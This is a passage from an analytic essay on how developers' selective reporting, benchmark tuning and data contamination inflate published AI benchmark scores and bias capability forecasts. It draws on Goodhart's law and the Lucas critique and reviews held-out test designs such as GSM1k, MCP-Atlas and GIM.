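After choosing a model, a developer chooses which of its scores to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025, were widely used.

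These figures do not prove that developers hid bad results. New benchmarks have had little time to spread, image models need different tests from code models, and Baack and colleagues did not count scores that appeared only in technical documents. But the researchers think the announcements probably leave out some of the tests the companies ran.

If developers leave out disappointing scores, the published ones are too high on average, even when each is accurate. Suppose a forecaster's trend correctly predicts that a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of twenty 500-question benchmarks. If its developer publishes only the ten best scores, they will average about 1.4 points above the trend. The results missing from the score matrix, the table of models and benchmarks that forecasters work from, would then be worse than the published ones, and methods that fill in missing scores from the published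 ones would overestimate them.

### Levels, rankings and trends

When every developer picks the best of ten variants for every release, all the scores are too high by a similar amount. The trend line is therefore too high, but the ranking and the slope are nearly right. The slope is slightly too low because scores vary less by chance near the top of the scale. At a true accuracy of 95%, the best of ten variants with independent errors scores 1.5 points too high, compared with 2.8 points at 80%, so a real gain of 15 points is measured as 13.7.

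Rankings become less reliable when developers choose from different numbers of variants. A company that picks the best of 100 variants will appear 4.5 points ahead of an equally good competitor that tests only one, again assuming independent errors. Unequal access to Arena data can change rankings in the same way.

A trend in scores becomes too steep if developers choose from more variants over time. Going from 10 variants for one model to 100 for the next adds at most 1.7 points in this example. That is small compared with the gains between model generations on a benchmark far from its ceiling, but it matters when only a few points remain. Adaptive tuning can add more because its effect is not limited by the logarithm. Developers can also steepen a trend by leaving a benchmark out of their announcements in years when they do badly on it.

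Forecasters who fit a trend only to record-high scores add another round of selection. If five developers release equally good models with a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors on the 500 questions are independent, the highest score will on average be about 2.1 points too high, even if no developer tested more than one variant. As more developers released equally good models, the record would keep rising without any improvement in the models.

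## How tuning changes the error of a forecast

A forecaster who extends a trend in public scores also extends the part of the trend that came from tuning. The resulting error depends on how the gain from tuning changes over time and on whether the forecast is of public scores, scores on unseen questions, or ability.

### The error for each kind of forecast

Suppose that ability, in points on the benchmark, starts at a and grows by b points a year, while the tuning gain starts at g and grows by k points a year. Without noise, the public score in year t is

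(a + bt) + (g + kt) = (a + g) + (b + k)t

A straight line through past scores has a slope of b + k, so its forecast for year t includes a tuning gain of g + kt. If ability keeps growing at the same rate, the error (forecast minus outcome) depends on how much of that gain the outcome also includes:

| What the forecast is about | Error |
|---|---|
| Public score | g + kt, minus the actual tuning gain in year t |
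| Unseen questions of the same kind | g + kt, minus the part of the actual gain that carries over to those questions |
| Ability | g + kt |

If tuning adds the same number of points every year, k is zero. The line then overestimates ability by g, but its slope is right, so it correctly predicts how much models will improve. If the tuning gain grows, the slope is wrong too, and the error in the forecast of ability grows by k points each year.

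The tuning gain can also shrink as models improve, for example when every model has memorised 30% of the questions. If ability rises from 40 to 50 to 60 in successive years, the public scores are 58, 65 and 72. A line through these scores gives a forecast of 79 for the next year, which is 9 points above the true ability of 70, even though the line rises 3 points a year more slowly than ability.

### Three years of scores

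Now suppose that ability is 40, 50 and 60 in years 0, 1 and 2, and that tuning adds 0, 4 and 8 points. The public scores are 40, 54 and 68. A forecaster who draws a line through the first two scores predicts 68 for year 2, which is exactly right. The same line gives 82 for year 3, when ability will be 70:

| Outcome in year 3 | Result | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Public score, if the tuning gain grows to 12 | 82 | 0 |
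| Public score, if the tuning gain stays at 8 | 78 | 4 points too high |
| Fresh test of equal difficulty, if no tuning gain carries over | 70 | 12 points too high |

Some of the gain might carry over to the fresh test. If the gain grows to 12 points and half of it comes from practice with the question format, the model scores 76 on the fresh test. The forecast then overestimates its score on unseen questions by 6 points and its ability by 12.

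The perfect forecast for year 2 does not help tell these cases apart. The public scores would also be 40, 54 and 68 if ability had grown by 14 points a year without tuning, and the fresh test in year 3 would then give 82. If ability had grown by 4 points a year and the tuning gain by 10, the public scores would be the same, but the fresh test would give 52. More years of public scores wouldn't help, since any b and k that add up to 14 fit them equally well.

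The forecaster could not detect this error from a prediction interval either. The width of the usual interval depends on how far past scores lie from the line. Here they all lie exactly on it, so the interval has zero width, even though the result on a fresh test could be 30 points lower than the forecast.

Tuning also makes forecast dates too early. The line through the public scores reaches 80 after 2.9 years, but ability takes 4 years. When the gain starts at zero and grows steadily, the forecast wait for any threshold is the true wait multiplied by b/(b + k), or 71% in this example. A constant gain of 8 points would instead make every forecast date too early by g/b, or about ten months.

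### Predicting a clean score from a public one

A forecaster who has clean scores for some earlier models, from a test that no developer tuned for, can estimate how public scores relate to them. Suppose that ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 12 points and the tuning gain with a standard deviation of 6, and that the two are independent. The best straight-line prediction of the clean score from the public score then has a slope of

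12² / (12² + 6²) = 144 / 180 = 0.8

A model that scores 10 points above the mean on the public benchmark will on average score only 8 points above the mean on the clean test, because some of its lead probably comes from tuning.

If the average ability is 60 and the average tuning gain is 8, the average public score is 68 and the prediction is

clean score = 60 + 0.8 × (public score − 68)

This corrects for the usual amount of tuning. But suppose a developer releases a model with an ability of 60 and a tuning gain of 14, which is 6 points more than the average for its predecessors. The model scores 74 in public, and the formula predicts a clean score of 64.8. The prediction is 4.8 points too high because the slope of 0.8 removes only a fifth of the extra 6 points.

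The slope also depends on which developers tune the most. If the developers of the best models also tune the most, with a correlation of 0.5 between ability and tuning gain, the slope falls to 0.71. If weaker developers tune more to catch up, with a correlation of −0.5, the slope rises to 1. A forecaster therefore can't safely apply a slope from one group of developers to another.

### Tuning shared by many benchmarks

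Forecasts based on an estimate of general ability combine scores from many benchmarks, which reduces the effect of tuning for any one of them. If the estimate is a plain average of ten benchmark scores, a developer who gains 10 points by tuning for one benchmark raises the average by only 1 point, and the model's score on that benchmark looks suspiciously high compared with the other nine. But if the developer gains 10 points on all ten, the average rises by 10 points and no benchmark stands out.

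The same thing happens on the common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If tuning has the same effect as t extra units of capability on every benchmark, the score of model m on benchmark b becomes

σ(α_b((C_m + t_m) − D_b))

and the scores reveal only the sum C_m + t_m. If t is the same for every model, comparisons between models remain correct, because the scale has no natural zero. If newer models have a larger t, estimated capability rises too fast.

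Converting capability into other units can turn a small difference in t into a large error. The researchers fitted a formula for METR's time horizon, exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), to models that METR had tested, so the fit already allows for the tuning typical of those models. If tuning adds 0.12 units more than was typical to a later model's capability score, the formula makes its time horizon 56% too long. The researchers found a difference of 0.12 units between benchmarks that laboratories report and those they don't, though it could have been due to chance.

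Tuning for particular benchmarks is easier to notice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. Either tuning for the two benchmarks or real skill in the two fields could produce this pattern.

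The error of a forecast also depends on the statistical method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises principal component analysis, which Pimpale and colleagues used in their forecasts, because it does not separate out variation specific to one benchmark. The resulting ability estimates would probably fit the included benchmarks too closely and work less well for new ones. Factor analysis, the proposed alternative, divides the variation in scores into a shared part and a part specific to each benchmark. It can assign gains from tuning for a single benchmark to the specific part, but it still counts gains from tuning for all of them as ability.

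*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The researchers see this as strong evidence for a general capability. However, practice in answering test questions could also raise scores on all ten benchmarks, and the analysis can't show how much of the factor comes from such practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, similarly considers it unclear whether converging scores reflect converging capabilities or optimisation toward a common target.

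An experiment in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides more direct evidence, because the researchers controlled what the models trained on. They selected pre-training data to resemble a core set of benchmarks covering world knowledge, common sense and language understanding. The resulting model scored highest on the core set but came only third on other tasks. An ability estimate based on the core set would have wrongly ranked this model first, even though the set covers a variety of subjects.

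### Scores near 100%

As scores approach 100%, differences between models become hard to see. A model at 0 on the logit scale scores 50% and a model at 1 scores 73%, a difference of 23 points. Models at 3 and 4 differ by only 3 points (95% and 98%), and models at 5 and 6 by about 0.4 points. On a test of 500 questions, a 0.4-point difference is about as large as its standard error, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better.

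The ceiling on scores also makes tuning harder to detect. A tuning gain of half a unit on the logit scale adds 12 points to a score of 50% but less than 2 points to a score of 95%. A small gap between a model's scores on public and held-out questions is therefore weak evidence that its developer did little tuning if both scores are near 100%.

A forecaster who overestimated progress can start to underestimate it once the public score reaches its maximum. If the three-year example continues, the public score is 96 in year 4 and 100 in years 5 and 6, while ability rises from 80 to 90 to 100. Between years 4 and 6, the public score gains 4 points and ability gains 20. Someone who looked only at the public scores might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

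Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the problem with a formula similar to the decomposition used here:

score = q + ξ + ε/B

q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias that includes contamination and tuning, ε is noise, and B is the benchmark's validity, or how well its questions separate the best models. A question contributes most to B if its difficulty is close to the best models' ability, and contributes less if developers have trained on it or optimised for its format. B therefore falls as models improve, and the scores become less informative.

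Harder questions increase B, which reduces the noise. But a larger B alone doesn't reduce the bias, because the formula doesn't divide ξ by B. New questions reduce the bias only if developers haven't tuned for them too. Esposito and Zhang expect hard questions to leak less often, because specialists write them in controlled settings and they circulate less widely. The ERNIE results only partly fit this expectation. Fewer of the hard GPQA questions leaked than of the easy OpenBookQA questions, but the leaked GPQA questions seem to have added more points.

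### Goodhart's law

Economists had a similar problem with forecasts in the 1970s. To control inflation, central banks began to set targets for the money supply, which they hoped would be easier to manage. Each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply whose relationship with national income had been most stable. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many of the relationships between money and income had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had targeted.

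The United Kingdom changed its monetary policy in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes the experience as troublesome and at times unhappy. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a relationship found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people now use the name "Goodhart's law" so widely that its meaning may be ambiguous.

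Tuning can change the relationship between a model's benchmark score and its ability. A forecaster might estimate that relationship from models whose developers ignored the benchmark. If developers later advertise their scores on it, they have a reason to raise those scores by any method that works, and the old relationship may no longer hold.

### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, published in 1976, made a related argument and worked it out mathematically. Governments used large forecasting models to compare policies. The models had the form

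y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data, such as how strongly firms react to a tax cut. Economists changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. A new policy can therefore change θ itself.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms buy somewhat more equipment if they think the credit is permanent, but they hurry to buy if they think it will soon end. Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and slower adjustment would probably make the ratio smaller.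 An economist who estimated the effect of permanent credits perfectly could therefore still make a large error in predicting the effect of a temporary one.

Developers are in the same position as these firms. How much they tune depends on what a high score brings them, such as publicity or customers. How much they tuned while a benchmark was obscure may therefore be a poor guide to how much they will tune once buyers start comparing models by it.

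Lucas accepted that the economic models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept them accurate by correcting for recent errors, for example by lowering an equation's predictions after they had been too high several times in a row. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. Refitting a benchmark trend whenever a new model comes out has the same limitation, because it can keep forecasts of public scores accurate while the tuning gain grows.

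Another of Lucas's examples uses the same arithmetic as the slope of 0.8. A seller notices that the price of his product has risen but can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. He should increase production only in the first case, so he reacts to a fraction of the rise:

variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

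If the general price level becomes more erratic, the fraction falls, and an estimate from years when prices were steadier overstates how much the seller reacts. Similarly, if the standard deviation of the tuning gain doubles from 6 points to 12, the best slope for predicting clean scores falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A model that scores 10 points above average on the public test is then likely to score 5 points above average on the clean test, while the old slope would predict 8.

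### How far the argument goes

Goodhart and Lucas give good reasons to think a relationship can break when incentives change, but they don't show that it must break or how large the break would be.

Goodhart calls his law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The relationships he describes broke down after the oil shock, a property boom and bust, and a sharp rise in inflation, which could have disrupted them even if central banks had set no targets. Central banks had also picked the measures with the best past records, and some of those records were probably due in part to luck. The chosen measures should then do worse afterwards, for the same reason that the best of ten model variants scores lower on new questions.

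Lucas's argument has a firmer theoretical basis, but it doesn't establish whether a forecast will be too high or too low. In his example about consumers who receive a growing addition to their income, the forecast effect can be larger or smaller than the actual one. He also thought the problem was only occasionally important for short-term forecasting. The direction of the error can be uncertain for benchmarks too, since a developer that loses interest in a benchmark may tune less for it, and the next public score would then fall below the trend.

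*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how such incentives might work. Six AI developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work over 40 rounds, while 51 groups of customers choose between them. A gap between scores and customer satisfaction appears when the benchmarks reward abilities other than the ones customers need and developers learn that spending on the rewarded abilities raises scores faster. This can happen without any developer setting out to cheat. Keeping the benchmark questions and scoring weights private reduced the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

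The simulation makes the mechanism plausible but provides no evidence about how large its effect is in the real world. Dave and colleagues built the mismatch between benchmarks and customers' needs into the simulation, and they present the results as hypotheses to test.

The measured effect of tuning varies across benchmarks. Years of reuse hardly affected the ranking of ImageNet models, whereas Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attributed newer models' lead on MMLU and GSM8K mainly to training on the kinds of tasks those benchmarks test. Goodhart's law doesn't give the size of the effect, so a forecaster has to measure it for each benchmark.

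### When extrapolation still works

Extrapolation predicts yearly progress correctly if the tuning gain is stable. A constant gap between public and private scores, such as 5 points for each of the last four releases, would be evidence of this if the scores were well below 100%. In the three-year example, if none of the gain carried over to the private test, the gaps would be 0, 4 and 8 points, which would show that the trend was too steep. To forecast practical work, the forecaster also needs results from tasks in a different format, because practice with the benchmark's format raises both public and private scores.

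Comparisons between models remain valid if developers put similar effort into tuning and get similar gains from it. One could check this by comparing the gap between public and private benchmark scores across companies' models, or by giving all models the same preparation and seeing whether the ranking changes. If all developers tune a little more each year, however, the trend will overstate everyone's progress even though the ranking stays correct.

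If a skill gained by training for a benchmark transfers to other tasks, a forecaster has no reason to correct for that training. The best evidence of transfer would come from comparing two copies of the same model, one with that training and one without, on tasks that the training did not imitate. In the experiment on pre-training data, selecting data to match a more diverse range of benchmarks produced broadly capable models, but selecting it to match the core set alone did not. Transfer is therefore more plausible when a developer trains for many kinds of task, but a forecaster still has to test for it on tasks outside that range.

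Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of a policy if it followed a fixed rule that everyone understood, because they could learn from how people had behaved under that rule. A benchmark can also have fixed rules, such as new questions every three months, kept secret, with one attempt per developer. After a few years, a forecaster could estimate how scores change under those rules and extend the trend with some confidence. If the benchmark's operators then published the questions or allowed unlimited attempts, developers would have new ways to raise their scores, and the old trend would predict later scores much less reliably.

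## What held-out tests can show

Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark's public questions and 72% on comparable hidden ones, part of the 8-point gap may come from leaked answers or from developers repeatedly choosing the model versions that scored best on the public questions. But the hidden questions may also be harder, or the public ones may have suited the model by chance. How well anyone can separate these explanations depends on where the hidden questions came from.

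### Four sources of unseen questions

| Design | What stays the same | What can differ | Tuning it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private split: testers write one pool of items, publish some and keep the rest | Authors, date, instructions, format | Difficulty, by chance | Leaked items, selection on the public items |
| Twin: testers write new items in the style of an old public test | Format, intended difficulty | Authors, date, actual difficulty | Leaked items, selection on the public items |
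| Dated items: testers use material that appeared after a model's training data ended | Source, format | Topics and difficulty, which drift over time | Leaks of older items |
| Altered items: testers change the numbers, wording or requirements of public items | Most of each problem | Difficulty of the changed part, mistakes in the changes | Memorised answers, habits tied to particular items |

Randomly splitting a benchmark into public and private questions gives the cleanest comparison because the two sets differ only by chance. But the testers have to make the split before they publish any questions. It is too late to do this for an old benchmark such as GSM8K, so researchers have to write a matching set of new questions and imitate the original authors' judgement about what makes a question suitable.

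Dated problems are most informative when several models' training data end at different times. If model A's data end in January and model B's in July, only B could have seen problems published in April. If those problems leaked into B's training data, B would have an advantage on them that disappears on August's problems. If August's problems were harder, both models would do worse on them.

Altered items keep the problem nearly constant, but they may keep too much of it. In one GSM8K problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 624. If a tester changes the problem to a seven-page letter and five friends, a model that memorised "624" will get it wrong. A model that memorised the method, which is to multiply everything together and then by 52, will still get it right, even if it can't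 solve a problem with a different structure. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, object that new numbers cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. They also cite evidence that models struggle more with larger numbers in otherwise identical problems, so a drop after such a change could be an arithmetic failure. (MaxxBench, which altered coding tasks, had the same difficulty in separating harder tasks from fitting to the originals.)

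### What a gap is made of

With any of these designs, the gap has much the same three parts as the drops in the ImageNet retests:

gap = gain on the public items alone + difference in difficulty + noise

The first term includes gains from leaked answers and from luck in selecting models by their scores on the public items. It excludes gains from practice with the question format, because these raise both the public and held-out scores and cancel out in the difference between them.

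If a model scores p₁ on n₁ public items and p₂ on n₂ hidden ones, the standard error of the gap is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

If the public and held-out sets each have 500 items and accuracy is near 80%, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(2 × 0.16 / 500) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The 95% margin is about 5 points either way, so a measured gap of 3 points is compatible with a true gap anywhere from −2 to 8.

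To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap at the usual 5% level, a tester needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.16 / 0.03² ≈ 2,800 items per set

Detecting a 1-point gap would take about 25,000 items. Adding hidden items reduces the margin of error only so far, because the public set has its own sampling error. With 500 public items, the margin stays at or above 3.5 points however large the hidden set is.

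Older models can help account for the difference in difficulty, because tuning can't explain the gap between public and hidden scores for a model released before the benchmark existed. If such a model scores 78% on the public items and 74% on the hidden ones, while a new model scores 82% and 73%, subtracting the older model's 4-point gap from the new model's 9-point gap leaves 5 points. The subtraction adds noise, but less than it would if the models answered different items, because an easy draw of public items favours both. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the margin of error on those 5 points is again about 5 points.

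Subtracting an older model's drop in percentage points from a newer model's can mislead when the older model is much weaker, as it usually is. If the hidden items are harder by 0.4 on the logit scale, a model that scores 50% on the public items will score 40% on the hidden ones and lose 10 points, while a model that scores 90% will lose only 4. Subtracting the weak model's 10 points from the strong model's 4 gives −6, which wrongly suggests that the strong model did suspiciously badly on the public items. Comparing the drops on the logit scale or choosing an older model with similar scores avoids this error. A model that solves almost nothing is not a useful comparison, because it fails on both sets.

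For a forecast, how fast the gap grows matters more than how large it is. If testers use the same two sets for every release, much of the difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out when they compare the gap across releases. In the earlier three-year example, the gap rose from 0 to 4 to 8 points, or 4 points a year. With 500 items in each set, accuracy near 80% and independent errors, the margin of error on that slope is about 3.5 points a year, so three releases would be barely enough to establish that the gap was growing.

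### GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, commissioned GSM1k to check scores on GSM8K. It is the best-known test built to match an existing language-model benchmark. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and then, without using a language model, wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. After a final audit, 1,375 of 2,108 drafts remained, and the team chose 1,205 whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

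In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported drops of up to 13 points on 1,250 problems. In the later version, prepared for the NeurIPS conference, they reported drops of up to 8 points on 1,205 problems. Among other changes, they let models write longer answers, because the old limit had cut some off mid-reasoning. The later figure is better to quote. The revision also suggests that a gap can depend on test settings unrelated to tuning.

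With about 1,200 new problems and 1,300 old ones, the difference between a model's scores on the two sets has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so a drop of 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly every release and size of the Phi and Mistral families also scored lower on the new problems, which is stronger evidence than one model's result.

Zhang and colleagues made three checks that GSM1k was not simply harder:

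- Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one new problem among four old ones and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

The human results suggest that the new GSM1k problems were, if anything, slightly easier, but 14 people are too few to detect a difference of a few percent. The two old models are even weaker evidence, since GPT-2 could solve hardly any problems of this kind and would have failed on both sets even if one were harder. The strong models are better evidence. Some of them, particularly the Claude models, did slightly better on the new problems, which would be unlikely if those problems were much harder.

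Memorization explains part of the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger gaps. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, which leaves most of the variation unexplained, and Zhang and colleagues think contamination is probably not the full explanation.

Zhang and colleagues found minimal signs of overfitting in frontier models. Either those developers were more careful to remove test questions from their training data, or their models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only its largest model. The best models also already scored over 95% on GSM8K, which left little room for inflated scores.

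A model whose score drops on new problems may still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters. A forecast based on Phi-2's public score would have been only somewhat too high for new grade-school problems.

GSM1k could serve as a held-out test only for a limited time. Its creators promised to publish it by June 2025, and models trained after its release may have seen the questions.

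### Three benchmarks with a private part

Newer benchmarks often include a private split from the start. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require an agent to find and combine real software tools. It divided the tasks at random into 500 public and 500 private. The public release includes the prompts, the facts a correct answer must contain, and worked solutions, so a developer could learn a lot from it.

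All but one of the models did better on the public tasks. The gaps ranged from −0.8 points for Kimi K2.5 to +9.6 for an OpenAI model:

| Developer | Models | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | +8.4 |
| Google | 4 | +5.2 |
| Anthropic | 6 | +4.8 |
| Open models (GLM and Kimi) | 3 | +3.8 |

Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps in this table as a reason to look further. They say the gaps are not direct evidence of memorisation, and they don't use them to rank companies by how much they tune. The average for open models, for instance, is low because of Kimi's −0.8, and the two GLM models must average about 6 points.

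At the models' typical pass rates, the margin of error on a single model's gap is 5 or 6 points. Every model attempted the same tasks, so if the public tasks happened to be easier, all the gaps would be larger. The gaps in the table average about 6 points, which is at the edge of what a random split would produce, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

Results for an older model suggest that leaked tasks may not be the main explanation either. The six OpenAI models include o3 Pro, released in June 2025. The smallest gap among the six is 7.0 points, so o3 Pro's gap is at least that large. No other OpenAI model's gap can exceed it by more than 2.6 points, a difference well within the noise. If the public tasks came out after o3 Pro, it could not have been trained on them, and something else would account for most of the gap in this group, perhaps an easier public half or the way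 these models were set up for the test.

GIM, a set of 820 reasoning problems from Meta, shows how much results on published and held-out problems differ when leaks are impossible, which most studies do not measure. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) kept all the problems private until they had tested the models, then published 615 and held back 205. They estimated each model's ability separately from the two parts. Across 47 configurations (each a model with a particular amount of thinking time), the two estimates correlated at about 0.97.

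The high correlation indicates that the two parts rank models in nearly the same way. Developers had not yet had a chance to tune, so the correlation is not evidence that they don't. A high correlation in a later round would not rule out tuning either, because the correlation would stay the same if every developer gained the same amount on the public problems.

The differences between the two estimates are more useful. Their median size was 0.13 units, on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3, and for one configuration in twenty the estimates differed by more than 0.45. Leaks caused none of these differences. Patel and colleagues plan to flag future models whose two estimates differ by more than two standard errors. Judging by the margins on their leaderboard, that threshold may be only about 0.12 units, which more than half of the clean configurations would exceed. If so, it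 would be better to compare a new model's difference with those of the 47 clean configurations and look closely only at values well outside their range.

Models can also score higher on held-out questions than on public ones. Daniel Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, wrote 142 questions on the country's clinical rules, such as which patients qualify for a funded vaccine. He published 30 and withheld 112. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) reports results for 28 models on both sets. On average, a model scored 3.8 points lower on the public questions (interval 1.5 to 6.3), and only 7 of the 28 scored higher on them.

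The interval reflects variation between models but not the choice of questions. For one model at 70% accuracy, the margin of error on a gap between 30 questions and 112 is about 18 points, and testing 28 models removes only part of this uncertainty because they all answer the same 30 questions. The public questions may be harder. A negative gap also can't rule out a leak. If the public questions were 10 points harder and leaked answers added 6 points, the gap would be −4. Epstein concludes only that the public questions are not easier for the models and says the comparison is not a test of contamination.

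### Tests made from new texts

Writing new questions by hand is slow, so some researchers generate them from recent publications. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such benchmark, ArxivRollBench. Every six months, a program turns passages from new papers on the preprint site arXiv into three kinds of multiple-choice question. The model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the missing sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. After one round of testing, the researchers publish the questions and stop using them, so outsiders can check the results without spoiling the next round.

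To estimate how far a public score overstates a model's ability, they compare it with a private score from the same field:

2 × (public − private) / (public + private)

A model that scored 80% on a public maths benchmark and 40% on the private questions would get 0.67. Liang and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the public result is unreliable. But solving a maths problem and putting the sentences of a maths paper in order are different tasks. A model could be good at solving problems and poor at ordering sentences without having seen any test questions, so the difference doesn't show how much of the public score came from cheating.

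They also calculate the measure from models' ranks, which removes any difficulty that affects all models equally but can't remove the difference between the tasks. Rankings on the three kinds of private question had correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The private questions therefore measure something related to what the site's voters like, but with correlations of that size, many models could change places for reasons other than tuning against the benchmark.

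*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tests 80 base models on how well they predict each next piece of a text, instead of asking them questions. The 7,000 text samples are from July 2026 and include news, fiction, scientific papers and computer code. A model that predicts well could compress the text into less space, so the score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Gemma-4-31B, for example, averaged 6.0%.

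Practice with multiple-choice questions should give little advantage on this compression test. The researchers found that models that compressed text better also tended to score higher on MMLU. A forecaster could therefore look for models that score much higher on MMLU than their compression would predict. Such a model may have had more practice with exams, although it may also know more about the exam's subjects. The method needs the probabilities that a base model assigns to the text, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

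Recently published text can contain old material. News articles repeat agency reports, and programmers copy old code into new files. Gemma-4-31B compressed C++ code to 3.2% of its original size and English fiction to 9.2%. Much of that difference probably comes from the repetitive syntax of code, but some may come from copied passages. Tan and colleagues themselves warn that recency alone doesn't make a test set clean.

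### Unseen questions of a familiar kind

GSM8K illustrates how much a held-out test can miss. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a 19-point lead that they attributed mainly to practice, while the largest gap between GSM8K and GSM1k was 8 points. The two studies tested different sets of models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but comparing GSM8K with GSM1k would barely detect the effect of practice. A small gap therefore supports forecasts about unseen questions of the same kind, but it is much weaker evidence about other work.

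The same problem affects ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and works out their rules. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the environments it uses for scoring hidden, but anyone can study the format. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain such a large rise on hidden environments, but the results don't show how much of it came from general improvement and how much from practice in similar environments.

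The foundation published a second score for Astra on the same day, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The 37-point difference comes from the harness, not from a public-private gap or progress over time. It doesn't prove tuning, because better handling of a long history could also help with ordinary work. A forecaster who compares developers should use the standard harness for every model, while a customer who will have OpenAI's features may care more about the higher score. Joining an old score from one harness to a new score from the other would create a jump in the trend even if the models hadn't improved.

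### How hidden questions stop being hidden

Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers typically don't train on data sent this way, but they kept a few finished problems out of GSM1k in case they were wrong. Patel and colleagues relied on agreements that prohibit the use of their data for training. Epstein refused data collection for most of his models but couldn't for three that he tested through a different service.

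Scores can leak information about a hidden test even when its questions stay secret. A developer who submits many versions of a model and releases the one that scores best benefits from luck on the hidden test too, unless the organiser restricts submissions or uses a method like the Ladder. This selection raises the private score, which narrows the gap between public and private scores and makes the model look less tuned than it is.

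A "private" test may be hidden from the public but legitimately available to a developer. OpenAI commissioned most of the original problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and has access to them, while Epoch withholds the solutions to a smaller holdout. This access is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models on both parts could help distinguish a gain from access from a difference in difficulty, which would affect every company's models. But with a holdout of 50 problems, the margin of error on a score near 50% is 14 points, so the comparison would only detect a large advantage. GIM has a similar conflict of interest, because its creators work at Meta and its leaderboard includes Meta's Muse Spark.

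Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. In October 2026 Epstein corrected an answer that did not follow the current guideline, and nobody has independently reviewed his answer key. A wrong answer in the key for the hidden part lowers the score of every model that answers that question correctly, which looks the same as a public-private gap. Publishing each set after use, as ArxivRollBench does, lets others find such errors but requires new questions for the next round.

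### A simulation of private benchmarks

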